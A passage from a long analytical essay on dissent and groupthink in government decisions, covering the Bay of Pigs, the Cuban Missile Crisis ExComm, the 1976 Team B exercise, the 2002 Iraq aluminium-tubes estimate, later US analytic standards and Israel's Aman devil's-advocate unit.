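More air cover might only have delayed the invaders' defeat. In their February evaluation, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (published by the State Department), the military chiefs had warned that the Cuban army could eventually overcome the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or the invaders received substantial reinforcements, and neither happened.

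### Who doubted the plan

The CIA's own analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro had massive popular support, but Bissell told Kennedy that a quarter of Cubans would actively help the invaders. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of one session of the inquiry, Kennedy received a daily intelligence bulletin that covered Cuba, but never a special intelligence briefing on the operation. He heard about the likely rising largely from the people planning the invasion.

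Military doubts reached Kennedy in a weaker form. Three officers who inspected the exiles' camp in Guatemala put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15, and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. The Joint Chiefs' report still predicted initial success. They had earlier given the Trinidad plan "a fair chance", a phrase that General David Gray, who led the review, had expected readers to understand as "not too good". Kennedy's new civilian advisers took it as an endorsement.

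Others doubted that anyone would believe the cover story. The *New York Times* had described the Guatemalan camp in January. In February Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, warned in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the operation. Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, learned of the plan only because he stood in for his superior, Dean Rusk, at a meeting. In a memorandum to Rusk, he urged that the government not go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, questioned whether Castro was worth an invasion, calling the regime "a thorn in the flesh" but "not a dagger in the heart".

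Secrecy made it hard for the doubters to find one another or check the claims. According to American Heritage, Bissell collected the papers at the end of each meeting, so advisers could not study them afterward. The History News Network's *Lessons Not Learned at the Bay of Pigs* argues that the operation also depended on a Mafia plot to kill Castro. If so, advisers who did not know of the plot were judging only part of the plan.

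Deference also discouraged advisers from objecting. The chiefs regarded the invasion as the CIA's business and thought it improper to volunteer opinions. Schlesinger feared that objecting would earn him a "name as a nuisance". Kennedy later said of Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that "it's hard to operate with legendary figures". On 4 April Kennedy invited Fulbright to put his case to the advisers, but then polled them on the plan without discussing Fulbright's argument, and did not call on Schlesinger.

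The planned retreat to the mountains shows how little effect the discussion had. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the men could still become guerrillas if the landing failed. Bissell replied that they would have to be withdrawn, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an official digest of the documents. Yet on 8 April Kennedy told Schlesinger that the men could "melt into the mountains", and around the same time Bissell gave Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, the same assurance. The inquiry found that this belief had greatly influenced the decision. The president had kept his earlier belief after hearing the correct answer, much as the laboratory participants kept their first impression after reading every fact.

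### The documents and Kramer's reassessment

The records show more argument than Janis described. General Gray's notes on the 4 April meeting appear in the same collection as Lemnitzer (1961), *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)*. In them, Rusk opposes the plan in front of the others, and Kennedy again suggests landing the exiles gradually, in groups of 200 to 250. A Marine colonel working with the CIA answers that Castro would eliminate the groups one by one. Gray wrote the notes three weeks after the defeat, when people had reason to remember opposing the plan. But Rusk had also argued in February for delay while the United States sought support from other American states. The advisers therefore knew of several alternatives to a large landing. The problem was that the officials who judged whether those alternatives would work were committed to the landing.

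Janis also accused Rusk of shielding the group from Bowles's objections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion* quotes Rusk's memoir, in which he wrote that he had reported the objections to Kennedy and had privately told the president of his own opposition. Rusk was defending himself, and even by his account the wider group did not hear Bowles's case.

Schlesinger's dissent also looks milder in the original documents. In his memorandum of 5 April, he concluded that the risks of invading "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning the plan, and he favoured continuing to infiltrate exiles quietly. In February he had suggested luring Castro into sending men to Haiti, to give the United States a better justification for acting against him. He objected to the method but largely shared the aim. Fulbright, an outsider, came closest to proposing that the United States tolerate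 Castro.

In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs. He concluded that Janis had overstated the influence of group cohesion and understated that of politics. On his reading, Kennedy had poor information and judged his options mainly by how they might hurt him politically. Cancelling the invasion would have meant bringing back hundreds of angry, armed exiles who could tell everyone what they had been doing. Dulles called this the "disposal problem" and also asked Kennedy whether he would be less anti-Communist than Eisenhower.

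Gleijeses (1995) interviewed many of those involved and concluded that the CIA and the White House wrongly assumed they understood each other. When Kennedy publicly ruled out American intervention five days before the landing, the exile leaders and their CIA contacts took his statement for clever misdirection.

Kramer's account explains well why cancelling seemed so damaging and why Kennedy kept trying to make the invasion less visible. It does less to explain why nobody checked the retreat plan against a map. It also does not entirely replace groupthink as an explanation. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, treat it as a revision of the theory, since a wish to keep political power might lead a group to suppress doubts. The difference matters most for the remedy, because a devil's advocate might have caught the error about the mountains but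 could not have reduced the political damage of sending the exiles home.

### The Executive Committee

The group was still intolerant of dissent just after the invasion failed. Bowles recorded that at a meeting on 22 April 1961, Robert Kennedy was "slamming into anyone who suggested that we go slowly". Two weeks later the National Security Council agreed that American policy should still aim at Castro's downfall. The president also blamed the CIA. He considered dismantling it and had Schlesinger study how the British organised their intelligence services, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2026) posted.

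On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He gathered about a dozen advisers, whom he later formally named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. On the first day they mostly discussed air strikes, on the missiles alone or on airfields as well, and a possible invasion. Kennedy said they would certainly take out the missiles. Rusk raised the possibility of a diplomatic approach, and that evening Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, outlined a blockade.

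The advisers then had six days before the public knew. Kennedy kept some of his campaign engagements to avoid suspicion, and his advisers spoke more freely when he was away. They had no formal chairman. The president asked his brother and Theodore Sorensen, his counsel, to challenge whatever the others proposed. Llewellyn Thompson, who had just returned from serving as ambassador in Moscow, advised on how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might react, and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson came in to argue for an air strike. On 19 October the advisers split into two groups. One wrote a detailed case for a blockade and the other for an air strike. Each paper included the speech Kennedy would give and the likely Soviet replies. The groups then swapped papers, criticised each other's and revised their own. Several of Janis's nine precautions come from these meetings.

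Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. It left him free to bomb later, and the Air Force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile. Janis's best evidence is that the same people moved in four days from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade, which had been a marginal option on the first day.

Historians can check participants' later claims against the tapes. Welch and Blight explain in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that only the president, and possibly his brother, knew the meetings were being recorded. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir presents him as a steady opponent of a surprise attack, but on the first evening's tape he wonders aloud about finding a pretext to invade. If anything, this makes the procedure look better than the memoir does, since he seems to have changed his mind.

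Political commitments also narrowed the choices in the missile crisis, the successful case. Kennedy and his advisers hardly discussed leaving the missiles where they were. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the American nuclear arsenal at about 27,000 weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. McNamara told the group that the missiles in Cuba were primarily a domestic political problem. But in September Kennedy had publicly promised not to tolerate such weapons. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he remarked on 16 October. Having made the promise, he thought doing nothing would invite further risks.

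### The secret missile agreement

On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested giving up the Jupiters a week earlier, and his colleagues had attacked him for it. On the tape of 27 October, Kennedy argues repeatedly that most people would consider the trade fair. Most of his advisers resist, fearing that America's allies would feel betrayed.

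That evening Kennedy took eight ExComm members into his office, where they agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiter missiles would be removed from Turkey. This would happen in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center, as long as Moscow kept the deal secret. Bernstein, in an earlier study of the trade, calls this a "hedged promise" and finds that the president had been more flexible from the early days of the crisis than the memoirs admitted. Kennedy did not tell the rest of the ExComm, including Vice-President Lyndon Johnson and the director of the CIA. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba on 28 October and tried to get the deal confirmed in a private letter. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* quotes the letter. Some of the Americans who knew of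 the deal did not fully acknowledge it until 1989, according to another National Security Archive account.

Janis developed his theory nearly two decades before that. The settlement he presented as a product of open deliberation included a concession that most of the ExComm had argued against and that several members never knew about. Secrecy and a small circle had protected a bad plan in 1961, and in 1962 they protected an option that the larger group would probably have rejected. Stevenson was attacked for having raised that option openly. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official who claimed that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938.

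### How far the comparison goes

The different outcomes are weak evidence about the effect of procedure, because too much else changed between the two decisions. In 1961 Kennedy had been president for less than three months when the CIA brought him a finished plan, a force already in training and a series of deadlines. Guatemala wanted the exiles gone by the end of April, the rainy season was coming, and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. In October 1962 there was no exile army to dispose of, and the advisers could all look at the same photographs. Nuclear war was an obvious danger, and Kennedy had learned to distrust confident experts. The group's membership had also changed more than Janis implied. Dulles and Bissell, who had dominated the earlier discussions, were gone, and Thompson, Sorensen and Robert Kennedy had joined.

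Beckner's thesis, *Decision-Making during Crisis*, covers Kennedy's handling of Vietnam as well as the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis. It found that the cases with more groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. The third case helps only a little, because all three come from one administration and a poor search for alternatives is part of the definition of groupthink.

The peaceful ending is also weak evidence, because it depended on Khrushchev and on luck. The ExComm did not know that some 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, about four times the CIA's estimate, or that they had battlefield nuclear weapons. If the same careful meetings had led to an invasion, the ExComm might now be a standard example of failure.

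The events of October 1962 are more informative than the comparison with 1961. They suggest that waiting a few days and having to write out rival plans can make a group less committed to its first idea. These measures did not get the missile trade a fair hearing, and it survived because the president himself wanted it.

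## American intelligence estimates: Soviet forces in 1976 and Iraqi weapons in 2002

During the missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers wrote rival papers and criticised each other's. In 1976 the CIA went further and let outsiders write a rival to a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies for the president and other senior officials. This annual estimate assessed the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces and could influence tens of billions of dollars of defence spending.

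### Why the CIA accepted a rival team

The agencies' record gave critics good reason to want a second opinion. Raymond Garthoff, who had drafted estimates at the CIA and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, reviews that record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In December 1957, soon after the Soviets launched the first satellite, analysts predicted that Moscow might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Later estimates were too low. In October 1964 analysts predicted between 400 and 700 missiles by mid-1970, and the Soviets had 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, had predicted no more than 900. The estimators had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. No agency dissented when they wrote in 1964 that the Soviets would not try to match the American total.

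By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, believed that the estimates still understated the Soviet build-up. In August its chairman proposed that outside experts examine the same secret data. William Colby, then the CIA's director, refused, with the other agencies' support, and later offered an internal review of past estimates instead. In *Team B* (1986), the historian Richard Pipes quotes the board's executive secretary, who recalled that the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the outside examination. Around the same time the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet national output going to defence from 6–8% to 11–13%.

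In June 1976 Bush agreed to three outside panels, together called Team B, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The government analysts drafting that year's estimate became Team A. The CIA easily staffed the first two panels, which had technical questions. For the third, it approached two other people before choosing Pipes, who taught Russian history at Harvard and had criticised détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Pipes asked CIA officials whether they wanted judges or advocates. He remembered them telling him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

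The agency gave Pipes a list of candidates, mostly military officers and defence scientists. He took two names from it and proposed others himself. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The panel's own report, released by the CIA as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the members as "deliberately selected" from experts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

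### What the panel on Soviet objectives concluded

The panel argued that the estimates suffered from "mirror-imaging", or attributing American motives to Soviet leaders. Analysts relied on satellites and listening devices, which revealed a great deal about weapons but little about their purpose. They couldn't interpret a weapons programme without some idea of its purpose, so they unconsciously applied American reasoning, in which the weapons could only be for deterrence because nuclear war would be mutual suicide. Pipes and his colleagues instead read Soviet military writings and concluded that Moscow sought superiority, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose its greatest near-term threat between about 1980 and 1983.

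This criticism resembles Eden's later account of the nuclear planners, who learned about blast from their measurements but almost nothing about fire. But the panel trusted its own assumptions just as much. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, and American intelligence had seen no working system. The panel found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems". By that reasoning, the panel would have had grounds for alarm whether or not American intelligence found a system. However, the panel also asked for a review by neutral scientists, and its firmest claim was only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

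Some of its other claims were easier to check.

| Team B's position in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviets might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| Civilian needs did not constrain Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to | Military spending grew about 2% a year from 1976, and weapons procurement hardly grew at all |
| Civil defence could eventually keep casualties in a nuclear war below about 10 million | CIA studies a few years later put immediate casualties at 40 million, including 15 million dead, even with shelters and evacuated cities |
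| The Soviets could secretly turn medium-range SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones | They converted none |
| Earlier estimates had understated the Soviet build-up | They had, for missile numbers in the 1960s and for military spending |
| Moscow did not accept mutual assured destruction as a doctrine | The agencies agreed in January 1977, but added that Soviet leaders recognised mutual deterrence as a fact |

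Garthoff concludes that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. He was not neutral about arms control, but the counts of bombers and missiles do not depend on his politics. He concedes that nobody can fully settle whether Soviet leaders privately believed they could win a nuclear war, but he knows of no evidence that they ever did.

From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. When Team B pushed for more alarming estimates in 1976, to correct a mistake of the 1960s, the estimates had already begun to err in that direction.

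### The case for Team B

Pipes complained that journalists and politicians asked why the panel had reached its conclusions and never whether they were true. The panel's defenders in the Senate made a similar point when the Select Committee on Intelligence examined the affair in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee examined only procedure and declined to say which side had been right about the Soviet Union. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican member, thought this made no sense, because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. He pointed out that the estimates had denied first that Moscow would match the American missile force, then that it would substantially exceed that force, and then that it would try for decisive superiority.

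Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, saw nothing wrong with choosing Team B members who disagreed with the agencies. The experiment was supposed to find out why the official estimates had been misleading, and a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed people who had doubted the "missile gap". Outsiders could also force a committee to face weak points in arguments it had grown comfortable with. Team B still has admirers, including the National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of the report in *From the Archives* (2025). The institute credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging and other faults that the institute thinks still distort American assessments.

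Moynihan proposed judging an argument by how well it predicted and explained events. In 1978, Team B seemed to do well on that test because estimates in the 1960s had been too low, but it seems to do much worse now. Ten years after the panel warned of growing Soviet confidence, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening country and offering concessions on arms. The panel had said it was studying what the Soviets wanted, not whether they would get it, but its forecasts went beyond Soviet aims.

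Participants also disagreed about its influence. On 5 November 1976 the two teams met at CIA headquarters, where the agency sent junior analysts to argue with generals, professors and former officials. Pipes recalled that one question left the agency's first speaker open-mouthed and unable to answer. Pipes suspected that Bush then had the official draft revised, and he thought later estimates were much better. Garthoff thinks the panel's direct effect was small and that new evidence explains most of the later changes. The Senate committee rejected a press report that the panel had completely reversed the estimate.

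### Independent views and a rival frame

The committee approved of outside review but found that the choice of members had determined the panel's conclusions in advance. It thought much better of the two technical panels, whose members had a real exchange with the government analysts and clearly helped them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how members were chosen, because narrow technical questions are easier to settle than a government's intentions. But the same agencies used the same procedure for all three panels during those months, and it worked best where the organisers had not chosen people for their conclusions.

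A pessimistic verdict is weaker evidence when the panel was chosen from known pessimists. Suppose that a panel with mixed views would reach such a verdict 80% of the time if the Soviet threat was greater than the agencies thought, and 30% of the time if it was not. That verdict should multiply the odds of a greater threat by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A panel of known pessimists might reach it 98% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so its verdict should multiply the odds by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.1.

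The pessimists' arguments may still be valuable, as Moynihan said, because a reader can check them one by one. But the verdict, which was the least informative part of the report, reached the newspapers in December 1976, while the report itself was still secret when Pipes wrote about it ten years later.

Team B strengthened one side of an existing dispute among the agencies. Military intelligence services had been dissenting along similar lines since 1974, and Gary Hart, a Democratic critic on the committee, noted that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department did. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C", which might have foreseen the Soviet Union's decline. Such a prediction was possible at the time, since Emmanuel Todd, a young French demographer, published a book in 1976 predicting that the Soviet system would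 collapse.

A better way of presenting disagreement appeared within weeks, in January 1977, when Bush sent officials an estimate of Soviet objectives that set out two lines of argument side by side. In the first, Moscow regarded decisive superiority as an attainable goal. In the second, it hoped for advantages but was too conscious of its economic weakness and its quarrel with China to count on them. Bush explained in his covering *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* that the paper was meant to help readers understand the argument rather than to resolve it, and admitted that there was very little hard evidence. The paper gave no probabilities and repeated arguments the agencies already had, but readers could see where the arguments differed and what each assumed.

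### From aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme

In September 2002 senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before they voted on authorising a war. The intelligence agencies produced it in about three weeks and judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

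Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of them, each 81 millimetres wide and 90 centimetres long, made of a high-strength alloy called 7075-T6. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it very fast inside a rotor, a cylinder that must be strong and light. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for rotors.

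Specialists at the Energy Department, which had most of the government's centrifuge experts, soon found a more ordinary use for the tubes, as casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq made with the same alloy and dimensions. International inspectors had seen such tubes at an Iraqi rocket factory in 1996. The tubes were too narrow and too long for rotors, and their walls were about three times too thick. Iraqi engineers had switched to better rotor materials before 1991.

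The CIA replied that the tubes were too expensive and too precisely made for rockets, and that Iraq had tried to hide the purchase. Army intelligence, which was expected to have expertise on rockets, agreed that the tubes were an unlikely choice for them. A presidential commission later found that the Army's specialists had lacked basic information about the rockets in question.

These arguments would have looked weaker if the analysts had asked how well each fact fitted the rival explanation, that the tubes were for rockets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Iraq was certain to hide a purchase of centrifuge parts and, because UN sanctions restricted such tubes whatever their use, 90% likely to hide a purchase of rocket parts. Learning of the secrecy then multiplies the odds of centrifuges by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Suppose also that tubes for rockets had a 90% chance of matching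 the known rocket's dimensions, and tubes for centrifuges a 5% chance. The match then divides the odds of centrifuges by 0.90/0.05, or 18. An analyst who only lists facts that fit the centrifuge theory would count the secrecy in its favour and could overlook how much the dimensions count against it.

### How the estimate presented the dissents

The estimate recorded the doubts about the tubes and named the agencies that held them. The opening summary called the tubes part of the "compelling evidence" that Iraq was enriching uranium again, and attributed this view to most agencies. A sentence in parentheses reported that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme. The department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted that programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the tubes were most likely for artillery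 rockets and saw no compelling case for an organised nuclear effort. Its dissent appeared in a separate box, with more detail towards the end of the document.

A careful reader of the secret text could therefore find the disagreement, but might easily misjudge its weight, because "most agencies" is a count of organisations and most of those in the majority had no centrifuge engineers. The CIA's public version, released the same month, made the weight even harder to judge. It stated that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and "some" thought they were for conventional weapons, but did not disclose that the doubters included the government's main experts on centrifuges.

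Political leaders had already stopped mentioning doubt. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney told an audience in Wyoming that the government had "irrefutable evidence" of a nuclear programme, meaning the tubes. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, *New York Times*, 2004) describes the tubes as a critical exhibit in the case for war. By September 2002 the dispute over them had gone on for more than a year, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the Senate that he had learned of it only that month. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of a book by the political scientist Robert Jervis, reports that Jervis counted Tenet's mismanagement among the causes of the failure.

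### Was it groupthink?

In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee reported that the agencies had shared a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It called this groupthink and cited signs such as consideration of few alternatives, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform and shared rationalisation. Analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence. The agencies had formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates and red teams, but the presumption was so strong that nobody used them.

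The presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. It found that analysts had started from Iraq's past behaviour and demanded strong evidence before changing their minds. They had also built new judgments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure, but thought that the climate had discouraged scepticism. One official told the commission that the Energy Department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. That would help explain why the department rejected the main evidence for the programme but accepted the conclusion.

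Jervis, who studied the estimate in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) and in earlier articles, thinks groupthink is the wrong diagnosis. Janis's theory is about small, close groups whose members meet face to face and value their unity. The work on Iraq involved hundreds of people in competing organisations, several of which disliked one another, and the argument over the tubes was fierce. Other countries' intelligence services, and many American opponents of the war, also believed that Iraq had illegal weapons. Even the State Department's bureau did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons.

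Jervis offers a simpler explanation. Saddam Hussein had built such weapons, used chemical ones and deceived inspectors for years, and before 1991 his nuclear programme had been further along than anyone outside Iraq knew. It was reasonable to infer that he was hiding something again. The truth, that he had given the weapons up but would not prove it, seemed less plausible. Jervis therefore doubts that better methods would have produced the right answer, though they should have made the analysts less confident in the wrong one. The analysts' main fault was to present a conclusion drawn largely from Iraq's history as if it came from recent evidence, so readers overestimated how much recent evidence there was.

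This is convincing about groupthink in Janis's sense. Baron's looser version, which requires neither a crisis nor a close group, fits Iraq better, but it fits so many ordinary groups that it does little to explain this failure. A shared frame may be a more useful explanation. The agencies asked how Iraq was hiding its weapons, and they collected reports that addressed that question. They had missed so much before 1991 that they had an obvious reason not to underestimate Iraq again, much as the missile estimators had overreacted to their earlier mistakes. Jervis's defence is also weaker for the tubes than for the estimate as a whole, because the people best qualified to judge the tubes had already put forward the better explanation in 2001.

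The estimate may have mattered less to the war than the inquiries imply. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, questions Jervis's emphasis on intelligence errors. It cites reports that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time and that the public campaign for war began before the agencies had written it. If so, a better estimate might have changed some votes in Congress but probably not the president's decision. Jervis thinks that accusations of political pressure have discouraged people from thinking carefully about why the analysts went wrong.

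### New rules for analysts

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The act required the director to appoint someone to check the quality of finished reports and to have the agencies carry out alternative analysis where appropriate. Some agencies had already set up standing red teams after the attacks of September 2001.

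The director issued the detailed rules in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in January 2015. They require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, to assess plausible alternatives and to explain any change from earlier judgments. Alexandra Gerber writes in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) that the revised directive also requires analysts to record why they set an alternative aside. Gerber, who once served on a military red team, wants military planners to do the same, because commanders can otherwise hear a warning and ignore it without giving a reason.

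The 2015 version also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for instance, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence, and may not put both in the same sentence. This distinction would have been useful in the Iraq estimate, where an analyst could have written that a nuclear programme was likely and, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this was low because the evidence was old or disputed.

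It is hard for one person to judge reliably whether a report meets these standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on the directive. Individual raters agreed poorly, even after training, but averaging the ratings of at least three people gave reliable scores. The standards can therefore be used for quality control, but the study doesn't show that reports with higher scores are more often right.

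### Tests of structured analytic techniques

The agencies also taught analysts structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and limit bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. An analyst who applied this method to the tubes would have seen that secrecy was consistent with both explanations, while the thickness of the walls was consistent with only one.

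For years the agencies promoted these techniques without finding out whether they worked. In a 2016 review for RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found few serious attempts to test them. Their own small comparison of published intelligence reports was fairly encouraging, because reports that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications. But nobody had assigned the techniques at random, so analysts may have chosen them for questions that already called for several scenarios. A broader report is also not necessarily more accurate.

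*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang et al., 2018) criticises the theory behind these techniques. Most of them aim to correct a bias in one direction, such as overconfidence, but analysts can err in either direction and a correction can overshoot. The estimates of Soviet missiles had been overcorrected twice by 1976. The paper also warns that breaking a judgment into many small steps gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent, so a technique can reduce bias and still make the answers less reliable.

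The experiments give some support to this warning. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a study that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method or to work without it. The task supplied the statistics needed to calculate each hypothesis's probability, so the researchers could check the answers. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes), and it may have increased inconsistency and error.

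*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) later reported an experiment in which the method did not improve accuracy and made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning that they broke the basic rules of probability more often. A second structured method, based on Bayes' rule, was no more accurate. Statistically adjusting each person's answers afterwards to make them coherent, and then averaging them across people, produced large gains in accuracy. Researchers have explored similar ways of combining judgments in forecasting tournaments run for the intelligence agencies.

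These exercises are short and use tidy evidence, so they reveal little about a technique's value in a months-long argument between agencies. Because they also supply the list of hypotheses, they can test whether a technique helps analysts weigh the listed explanations, but not whether it helps them think of others. RAND's small comparison is still the more relevant evidence on that second question.

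## Permanent challenge offices in Israeli intelligence and the American military

Structured techniques rely on analysts to question their own conclusions. A government can also give that job to a permanent office, whose staff challenge the official view whether or not anyone asks. Israel has had such an office since the 1970s. The American armed forces set up many after 2003 and have since closed a good number of them.

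### The Israeli assumption of 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Aman, the Israeli army's intelligence directorate, had watched both armies gather at the front but judged war unlikely almost until the attack. Few people in government could contradict that judgment, because Aman also wrote the assessments the cabinet relied on.

Israelis still call Aman's reasoning "the conception". As Wagner (2024) explains in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, analysts assumed that Egypt would go to war only to recover all the land it had lost in 1967. They reasonably ruled out such a war because Egypt lacked the means to fight it, so they concluded that Egypt would not attack and discounted the evidence of its preparations. President Anwar Sadat was planning a smaller war, which they had not seriously considered. He meant to cross the Suez Canal,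 hold a strip of the far bank and force a return to diplomacy.

The conception had also served Aman well in the spring of 1973, when its chief correctly predicted that Egypt would not carry out its threats, while the army spent money preparing for war. In the first days of October, a lieutenant in Southern Command's intelligence section wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. American analysts also misjudged the danger. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) quotes an American bulletin from the day of the attack, in which analysts judged that for Syria's president "a military adventure now would be suicidal".

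The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed Aman's leaders for clinging to the conception. It wanted other agencies to build up their own research so that the cabinet would not depend on a single assessment. Aman itself gained a small department to challenge its conclusions. The department's formal Hebrew name means something like "review" or "control", but most people call it the devil's advocate unit.

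### How the devil's advocate unit worked

Kuperwasser (2007), a general who had recently led the research division that the unit criticised, describes the unit favourably in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. He says its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. The staff wrote papers arguing against the division's assessments and examined disasters that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their papers went straight to the head of Aman and the main decision-makers, so the research division could not hold them back. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion.

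On paper, this gave the unit nearly everything a challenger could want, but some of the people who worked there remember it differently. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew history of the unit by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, quotes Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a former head, who recalled that opponents in meetings attacked the unit because its arguments rested on hypotheses, and that it was much better at analysing than at persuading. The research division had far more people, who knew the sources and the subject in more detail, so it could often answer a challenge by pointing to something the unit had missed.

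*Intelligence Supervision*, the Israeli research institute INSS's review of the book, describes a related dilemma. If the unit criticized the analysts too sharply, it damaged its relations with them and could lose its place in the discussions where they formed their views. Talking to them earlier made criticism easier to accept, but also brought the unit closer to the people it was supposed to challenge. Sometimes the unit struggled to find a claim to dispute because the analysts had mixed several arguments together or stated them too vaguely.

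The historians found that the unit's effectiveness depended strongly on how far the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit. This is a serious weakness, because the head of Aman is the person whose judgment most needs challenging. Aman also tried to spread the idea, but similar bodies in Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) and Shin Bet (the domestic security service) had little success, as did a joint one for all the agencies.

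Sternberg and his co-authors don't think the unit should be judged by how often it was right. They reason that if a few people regularly made better assessments than the whole research division, Aman ought to replace the division with the unit. They value the unit because it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence. This is reasonable, but it leaves no obvious way to tell when the unit has stopped influencing the division. It would help to know how often the unit's papers led the division to change a judgment, look for new information or explain in writing why it disagreed. Wagner mentions research by Eyal Pascovich showing that the unit had improved some decisions, but little about its process is public.

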